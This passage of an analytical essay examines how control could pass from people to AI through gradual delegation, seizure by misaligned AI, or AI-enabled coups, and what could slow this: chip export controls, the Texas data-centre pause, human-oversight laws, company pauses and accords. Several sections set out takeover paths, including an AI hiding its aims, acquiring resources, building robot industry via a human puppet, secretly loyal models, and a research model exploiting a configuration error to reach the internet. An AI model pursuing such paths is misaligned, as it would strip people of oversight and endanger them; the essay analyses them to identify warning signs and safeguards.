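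Binder has sketched a solar power system that could do much better, using thin plastic panels that last only a year. He estimates that the system, including its power lines and the factories that make it all, could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built one, and it depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale. He also thinks that production of vehicles, robots and chips may be harder to speed up than energy production, because their supply chains are longer. It seems physically possible for the power supply to double every few weeks, but neither the panels nor the rats are evidence that a whole industrial economy could grow that fast.

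## How control could pass from people to AI

An economy of machines could double every year and still make whatever its human owners ordered. People would lose control only if they lost the power to give those orders, which could happen in three ways. They could hand decisions to AI bit by bit until they couldn't take them back. AI systems could seize power against people's wishes. Or a few people could seize power by using machines in place of the soldiers and workers that rulers have always needed.

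### Delegation

Control could pass by delegation in five steps:

1. AI makes some decisions better or more cheaply than managers and officials do.
2. Organisations that hand over these decisions do better than those that don't, so the others copy them.
3. People lose the jobs, skills and income that gave them influence over the organisations.
4. The organisations gradually stop serving people.
5. People notice but can't reverse the change.

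*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this process. It distinguishes explicit control, which people exercise deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, from implicit control, which people have because firms and governments need them. Workers have received about 60% of American income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to pay people for their work and make things those people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions useful to people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

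They expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide. Workers would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people would be able to do the work even before AI was ready. So far, competition seems to reward delegating to AI in programming but not in shopkeeping, where Andon's AI managers have mostly lost money.

A small advantage would add up over time. Suppose half the firms in an automated economy keep people in charge, and this slows their growth from 0.3 a year to 0.2. After 20 years, their share of the economy would have fallen from 50% to 12%, although their output would have grown about 55-fold. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, for example because AI-run industries outbid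 them for land and energy.

### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about this kind of competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that advises managers, and before long it does the managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

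The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. Customers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that the firms are doing harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the firms must stop, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

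Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. In the bank version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition drives all of them, and shutting down one company's AI would only let a rival take its place.

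The ending of Critch's story depends on AI with the wrong aims as well as on competition. Critch assumes that the firms' real objectives are opaque and came from training that rewarded productive business practices. A fully automated firm whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could trade with other automated firms and grow just as fast, and its shareholders would want enough oxygen to breathe. Such firms might still pollute the air that all their owners share, as firms do today, but the owners would have the money and a strong reason to stop it.

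Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests even if every AI did its assigned task correctly. The argument is more convincing about people who own no shares than about humanity as a whole, because a firm that serves its owners perfectly has no reason to look after anyone else.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. In the scenario where nobody intends to kill, people come to see robots as friends and some countries give robots legal rights. From 2030, robots work as legal persons and soon become most of the world's consumers and a majority of its voters. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops,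 so landowners cover their fields with panels and people starve.

One step in this story is less convincing than the production web. A firm that refuses to use AI may go bankrupt, but it is hard to see what would force a parliament to give robots the vote. The story's dates are also far earlier than most forecasts in the last few sections, although the order of events doesn't depend on the dates.

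### States that need fewer citizens

Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has kept governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can often ignore their people. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, he warns, every state could become a petrostate. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments also depend on officials and police officers, who can use their own judgment or refuse an order.

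Evidence from oil states supports a weaker version of this claim. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980 oil-rich countries have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to support dictatorship. Oil may therefore do more to protect existing autocrats than to destroy established democracies. But even oil states need human soldiers and police, so a fully automated state would depend on its people less than any oil state does.

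Lost income could also harm people directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sequence in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. A government could prevent this by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would then have economic power over citizens who no longer funded it. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live mainly on state payments and politicians still compete for their votes, but their countries still need other people to work.

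### Whether people could take decisions back

The simplest objection is that owners and voters would keep their legal powers. Andon could switch Luna off tomorrow, and a parliament can repeal any law that an AI drafted. These powers are worth less if nobody can do the AI's work, but people would have many years to notice that they were becoming dependent.

AI could also make people more powerful. A voter might have an adviser that reads the whole budget, checks what politicians promised and finds other voters with the same complaint. Today only lobbyists and large organisations can afford that much expert help. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would then rely on AI to review other AI. That would be a serious problem if the same few companies supplied both the government's systems and the voters' advisers. It would be much less serious if voters could choose advisers from competing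 suppliers.

Past automation did not end democratic control either. Many countries gave more people the vote while machines were taking over farming and weaving. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines replaced particular tasks and still needed human workers, so employers and governments continued to need people. This answers the objection well, but it also means that the collapse they predict has no historical precedent.

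Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they believe is coming, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause major conflict long before AI was able to take control. Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would win, and a violent conflict could itself be a disaster. But he gives a good reason to doubt any forecast that simply extends present trends.

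Step 5 is the weakest, because delegation becomes permanent only if people miss every earlier chance to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for governments to protect workers.

They suggest tracking delegation by measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose similar measures for AI research in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, including whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its pace. These figures would show how much people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A bank or ministry could test that by working without its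 AI for a week, as hospitals practise for power cuts. If the exercise caused more disruption every year, or organisations came to think it too risky to try, that would be evidence for this route. It would be evidence against it if organisations regularly took work away from AI without much loss.

### Seizure by AI systems

An AI might instead take power deliberately. It would need aims that conflicted with people's, and enough money, computers and helpers to pursue them. It would also need control of a government or an armed force, and would then have to keep its hardware running while people tried to stop it.

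Such an AI would not have to be much smarter than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together. Working together would be hard, though, because separate AI systems might have conflicting aims or report one another.

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that an AI that did this today would probably destroy itself too. Power plants need people to run and repair them. AI Impacts estimates that processors last five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones. (Most data centres would lose power within days anyway.)

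AI Impacts also considers several ways round this:

- The AI could work out how to run the supply chain by itself. But unless it had tested every necessary skill, it would be staking its future on abilities it had never used.
- It could test the skills first. People would find this much easier to detect than a hidden aim, because making chips and running a power grid are hard to conceal.
- It could persuade or force the experts to keep working. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than manipulating a small group that the AI could choose, because it would need the cooperation of the particular people who had the skills, all over the world.
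- It might not care whether it survived. But an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power in the first place.

One reader complained that the post overlooked obvious partial solutions because it didn't try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. For example, an AI that kept the grid running and could repair its own servers would have several years before it lost half its processors. The post's argument also assumes that the AI judges its own abilities correctly. An overconfident AI could kill everyone and then fail to keep itself running.

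The strongest reply to AI Impacts is that an AI could wait, because it might not need to hide its work. Companies already want automated chip plants and factories full of robots. If they built these for profit, an AI with hidden aims could openly practise every skill it needed while people paid for the electricity. But waiting would be risky, since developers might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model.

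An AI that didn't want to wait could try to build the robots itself. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI taking over one country through a human puppet, building an industry there in which robots make more robots, and only then attacking everyone else. The essay gives a guess of about a year for the building and acknowledges that chip plants would be the main difficulty. This guess looks far too low, given how long TSMC took to build a chip plant in Arizona. The essay also says that other countries could attack the industry if they discovered it before it was finished. Building this industry without being stopped is the weakest step for an AI that wanted to replace people.

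### Ruling people or replacing them

An AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive people, but it could rule them while still depending on their work, as human dictators do. It would need enough people to obey it, and it might get them to do so by paying them, threatening them or hiding who was giving the orders.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which AI takes control well before it could do without people. AI systems already run many companies by giving instructions to human employees, because the law doesn't let AI use robots in public. Two AI systems then seize power, and a large minority of people side with them in the war that follows. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI rule. The AIs later secretly build enough robots to run the economy, after which they no longer have a reason to keep people alive. By then people have no government of their own that could investigate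 what the AIs are doing.

In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, describes a scenario in which AI transforms the economy before it takes control. Superintelligent AI directs robots, or coaches unskilled workers through building tasks by phone, and whoever does this first gains a huge economic and military advantage. Kokotajlo expects that AI would then take over by default and that people would die out, because the AI could pursue its goals better without them. The AI needs no secret factories in this scenario, because people build the machines that replace them.

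If an AI wanted only to rule, its weakest step would be taking command while people could still cut its power. It would have to keep its aims secret until enough officials, soldiers or power workers were willing to protect it. Ajeya Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that even an AI trying to seize power with today's technology would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for this. Warning signs would include a model that secretly copied itself, acquired money or computers without permission, or recruited people to protect its servers.

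This route would seem less likely if models in tests had real chances to gain power unnoticed and repeatedly didn't take them. Good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones, though, because a capable model might behave well after detecting signs of a test. A continued need for millions of specialists would also be reassuring, since AI Impacts' argument depends on there being people whom an AI couldn't easily replace or control.

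### After AI production supremacy

Cotra's scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy also shows how people's bargaining power could disappear as machines took over the production of AI:

| Stage of AI production | If everyone stopped work | What people could achieve by refusing to work |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Production stops | They could stop AI, if enough of them refused |
| Adequacy | Machines produce a little | They could cut production drastically |
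| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without the machines | They could slow production |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Nothing |

Adequate machines might keep some AI running but be unable to expand it. If they could make a million processors a year without people, and 9% of all processors failed each year, they could keep about 11 million running (1 million / 0.09). AI could then survive human extinction, though with fewer processors than people would have made for it. It would not meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency until it could expand again.

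Supremacy comes well after self-sufficiency. Cotra says on Planned Obsolescence that she expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data than today's. She thinks supremacy in production would then mostly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. That last stage is the least certain part of her schedule because it depends on the disputed forecasts about robots and chip plants.

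To reach AI production supremacy, machines alone would have to be better at mining, building and repairing than any combination of people and machines. Cotra argues that people would then be "worse than useless" at any physical goal that an outsider could check, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

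Her claim about ability is reasonable, because machines that could do all this could almost certainly make and use weapons too. Governments could still keep people in command of weapons and accept slower forces, though a rival might then gain an advantage by removing people from its own command. Supremacy wouldn't make AI want to take over, but it would change how people could respond to a mistake. Before supremacy, workers who discovered that an AI had dangerous aims could damage it by walking out. Afterwards, a walkout would make the AI's industry run better, so people would need some other way to stop it.

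### Seizure by a small group

An AI's aims matter less if it does exactly what a few people tell it. Dictators have always needed thousands of others to fight, keep records and run the economy, and those people can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and other commanders obeyed. Rulers can get round one refusal much more easily than thousands, but automated forces might not refuse at all.

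*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group could use AI to seize power. In a military coup, the group would take over AI systems that the armed forces already use. With "self-built hard power", a private group would make its own AI-controlled army. In "autocratisation", an elected leader would use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Someone could prepare for any of these by training a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it worked normally for its owners until it had a chance to help that person.

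A private army would be the hardest of these to build. Suppose a company's automated factories produced 1% as much as the rest of the country. If they doubled their output every year and the rest didn't grow, they would take 6.6 years to catch up, and the government would almost certainly notice. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, the government doesn't stop robotics companies from growing because legislators spend years disagreeing about how to regulate them. The companies can soon mine materials, manufacture goods and defend themselves without outside help, and their staff become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. When one company attacks foreign drone bases without permission, its own government sends in law enforcement, and the conflict grows into a global civil war. The scenario is much less plausible in a country where officials can inspect the factories and cut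 off their power while they are still small.

A coup or a power grab by an elected leader would need no new industry, because whoever seized power would start with the state's existing weapons and factories. It also wouldn't need full automation. A ruler with loyal machines in the police and army could force people to keep working in chip plants and mines, so such a takeover could happen long before AI was self-sufficient.

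Automated industry would matter more in a contest between countries. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. If output instead doubled every 20 months, as in his simpler example where both countries reinvest only half of it, the same head start would give 2.3 times the production. That advantage is still large but less decisive, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons. Binder adds that a country with a small population could also become a great military power, so a small group would have more countries to choose from.

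The weakest step is getting sole command of the machines before anyone else can respond. Armed forces use equipment from many suppliers, and several agencies usually share control of the forces. The group would have to bypass all these suppliers and agencies or find one AI system they all depended on. It would also have to trust an AI that it might not understand. If that AI had aims of its own, the group could lose power to the machines after the coup succeeded.

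Evidence for this route would include weapons that one person could order into action and no other human could stop, leaders who replaced independent officials with AI that obeyed only them, and hidden loyalties in models that governments use. Evidence against it would include armed forces that required several independent people to approve any use of automated weapons, and outside inspectors who could reliably find loyalties that testers had planted in a model. If a military AI ignored a lawful order, investigators would have to find out whether it was serving a hidden human master or itself, and they might not be able to tell until somebody claimed power.

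## What could slow or stop it

Governments and companies have strong reasons to build automated industry. Forethought expects cheap physical labour to relieve hunger and disease, and to give everyone the comfort only the richest people have now. Binder thinks this could happen about a decade after full automation. He adds that robots could provide round-the-clock personal care, which ageing countries would badly want. The owners of the first factories would make large profits while human labour was still expensive. A state could also use the factories to make drones and shells without finding workers.

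These benefits make any delay expensive. If output doubles every D years once growth starts, a delay of L years leaves output at this share of what it would otherwise have been:

share = 2^(−L/D)

If the doubling time D is one year, a four-month delay makes output at any later date 21% lower than it would have been, and a two-year delay makes it 75% lower. No country falls behind the others if they all wait, but one that waits alone gives its rivals a head start. It therefore has good reason to refuse to wait unless it can hold them back too.

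### Chips and lithography machines

Chipmaking is the easiest part of the supply chain to block, because so few companies can do it. ASML sells so few extreme-ultraviolet machines that governments can track nearly every one. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019. The United States and Germany could also stop deliveries, since ASML makes the light source in California and Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany. All three governments could also block spare parts and service visits, which would gradually disable the machines customers already have.

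American limits on chip sales show how companies can get around such a check. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence was the second-tier H200. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. Chinese companies could also rent computing time in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department moved that month to restrict this remote access and to examine chip exports to several countries more closely, amid an investigation into possible smuggling.

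Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but the restrictions give it a strong reason to catch up. By 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced phone processors with older lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. A blockade also leaves existing computers running. If processors failed at the rate seen in Meta's cluster, a country that could buy no new ones would still have half its old ones working after nearly eight years.

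### The Texas pause

Large data centres usually need a connection to the grid, which regulators can refuse. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to join the state's main grid and told regulators not to approve any more connections until the audit was finished. Large electricity users had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of that, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its study of how much power the first group of projects could have.

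Abbott was concerned about electricity, water and the effects on neighbours, not about AI taking control. That may make it easier to win votes for such a pause, because people can dislike a noisy building that uses a lot of water without agreeing about the risks of AI. In September Loudoun County, Virginia, a major centre of the industry, also voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

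The Texas order had gaps. About 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's grid, and The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that the order might not cover projects there or data centres that generated all their own power. On 21 September Abbott therefore told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data centres too. The agency's permits cover air pollution, so the halt could also delay sites with their own gas generators. But *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The agency said it had suspended the permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff had to review paper applications.

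Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. Later that month the environmental agency resumed processing permits, after his office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. ERCOT had replies from 93% of 465 projects but wasn't due to report its findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

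The environmental pause lasted less than two months. It may return, because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. A pause in one state can delay developers while they find new sites, but it can't reduce the total number of data centres by much if they can build elsewhere.

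### What inspectors could see

Governments could agree to limit automated industry and inspect one another's sites. Satellites can photograph a gigawatt data centre under construction and detect its heat once it is running, but smaller sites are easier to disguise. A warehouse with a 10-megawatt supply could hold about 83 of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks, or 6,000 processors. On Binder's central figures, those could control about 24,000 robots.

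The robots would be much harder to hide than the computers. To expand an industry, they would need mines, smelters, power stations and factories, with lorries or trains running between them. Inspectors could therefore estimate how fast the industry was growing even if they missed some of its computers. They would have more trouble finding out who was in charge, because a factory looks much the same from above whether a manager or an AI gives the orders. For that, they would need access to the factory's software and records.

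### Replicators that need something from outside

Designers can also limit self-replicating machines by making them depend on something they can't get for themselves. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, drew up guidelines for molecular nanotechnology after a workshop in 1999. Their first principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest several safeguards:

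- The replicator needs an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature.
- It receives its building instructions by broadcast, so it can't make copies when the transmitter is off.
- It encrypts any plan it carries, so that a copying error scrambles the whole plan and the machine can't evolve.
- It stops working on a fixed date.

Biologists have tested the first of these safeguards in living cells. In 2015 George Church's laboratory at Harvard reported bacteria that needed an artificial amino acid to make several essential proteins. The researchers put about 100 billion of the bacteria on plates without the amino acid and found no survivors after a week. Making several proteins depend on the amino acid was safer than changing only one, because a mutation in a single protein could let a cell survive without it.

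Several safeguards can be far more effective than one, if they fail independently. Suppose that N machines each have k safeguards, and that each safeguard fails with probability p. Then

expected escapes = N × pᵏ

If each safeguard has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given machine, and there are a trillion machines, a single safeguard would allow about a million escapes. With three independent safeguards, the chance of even one escape would be about one in a million. But this calculation covers only accidents. Someone who wanted an unrestricted replicator could leave out all three safeguards, and the Foresight guidelines are voluntary.

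If ordinary automated factories had to buy their chips from a plant that people controlled, those people could hold the factories to linear growth by keeping deliveries constant, as with the lunar factory's imports. But the factories' owners would have good reason to make the chips themselves, either to save money or to stop depending on the supplier. A regulator would have to stop them from building a chip plant, which would be much easier than stopping them from building a screw factory.

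Forethought considers some self-replicating machines that are built to stop copying themselves and others that take instructions broadcast from outside. In its version, AI sends the instructions, which could prevent the machines from spreading by accident but wouldn't protect people from the AI. To use the broadcast as a check on AI, people would have to control the transmitter and understand what each set of instructions would build.

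### Laws that require a person

No country appears to have a law specifically about physical self-replicating machines. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists "self-replicating" models among the possible dangers of the most capable AI, but this refers to software. Many countries regulate genetically modified organisms, and those rules would cover some replicators made from living cells.

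More general laws would still apply. If an automated factory built a second one, the owner would need land for it and, in most places, planning permission and pollution permits. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, so a company would need a government's approval to land a self-copying factory on the Moon. Officials could therefore slow physical replication one site at a time, as long as they didn't let AI issue the permits.

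The AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include decisions about dismissals and public benefits, and safety functions in the supply of electricity and water. National regulators can fine companies that break this rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

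This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Even then, it will not cover most of what an automated economy does. The Act exempts military systems, and software that only buys steel or schedules production would not normally count as high-risk.

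In 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss a worker, after its governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. The ban would probably have made little difference at Andon Market, where people reviewed Luna's recommendation before carrying it out. A law like this makes someone responsible for the dismissal, but that person could still approve every recommendation without thinking.

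Company law has the same weakness. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one director to be. This keeps an AI off the board, but the directors can do whatever it recommends. British law doesn't limit how many companies one person may direct. Someone who was the only director of 500 companies and worked 2,000 hours a year could spend four hours a year on each.

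Directors who neglect their duties can be personally liable, which gives them a reason to be attentive. But some kinds of company might not need a human director. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American law would allow a limited liability company with no human members to follow an agreement that hands its decisions to software. Other lawyers dispute this, and legislators could close the loophole if a court agreed with him.

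### Pauses and accords

AI companies can stop their own work without waiting for a law. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

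OpenAI paused to fix a particular problem and expected to start again. The pause is decent evidence that a company will accept a short delay when its own security has failed, but little evidence of whether it would stop for years while competitors carried on. Outsiders also can't easily tell when it is safe to resume. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, and in October they said they had not verified the repairs.

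Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed in September to a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the government was considering making it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

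The auditors could be a weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the question is a good one because an auditor hired and paid by an AI company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Even if the audits are excellent, none of the December commitments limits how many factories AI may run or how fast they may multiply.

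The United States and China have only held talks and reached a spoken understanding. In September they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

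After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders did put their position on nuclear war in writing, in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

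Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, commanders might come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer approving 100 strikes an hour could technically be "involved" in all of them, but would have an average of only 36 seconds for each.

The understanding also covers only the use of force, so both countries could honour it while racing to build automated weapons factories. A treaty limiting such factories looks unlikely for now. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

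### Would some country always say yes?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because he thinks some government would allow it. If one American state bans the robots, companies can build in another. If the United States refuses and China doesn't, China gets a much larger industrial base. If both refuse, they still have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and a country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years.

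History offers some evidence that countries can agree to give up a profitable technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer, so governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out and to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside the agreement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. However, manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs, and no substitute for automated industry would give a country the same growth.

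Rival states have also limited weapons that they considered decisive. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and they scrapped many existing and unfinished ones. Battleships suited a treaty because they took years to build and were easy to count. The countries then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. The agreement restrained the largest navies for about 14 years, until Japan let it lapse at the end of 1936. Like battleships, automated factories are large and slow to build, though they can also build more factories.

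An international ban can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Laboratories are much easier to hide than an industrial economy, so this precedent applies more to AI software than to mines and robot factories.

The history of nuclear weapons supports Binder's argument better. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections, alliances and controls on uranium and plutonium evidently helped limit their spread. Yet North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, built them despite severe sanctions, and one such country is enough for Binder's argument.

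A small country would find automated industry harder to start than he suggests. It would need advanced chips or lithography machines from abroad, at least at first, and the few countries that supply them could refuse to sell. If it started with 1% of the world's output and doubled it every 20 months, it would also need 11 years to match the rest of the world combined, even if the rest didn't grow, and other countries would notice long before then.

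If one country automated its industry first, other countries might cut off its supplies, but they might also copy it. Copying would become more tempting each year as that country grew richer and better armed, and any government that supplied the chips could earn a share of the profits. For these reasons, I think an agreement between the United States, China and the main chip suppliers could hold back automated industry for perhaps a decade, but probably not permanently. They would have to agree before any of them had a lead it didn't want to give up.
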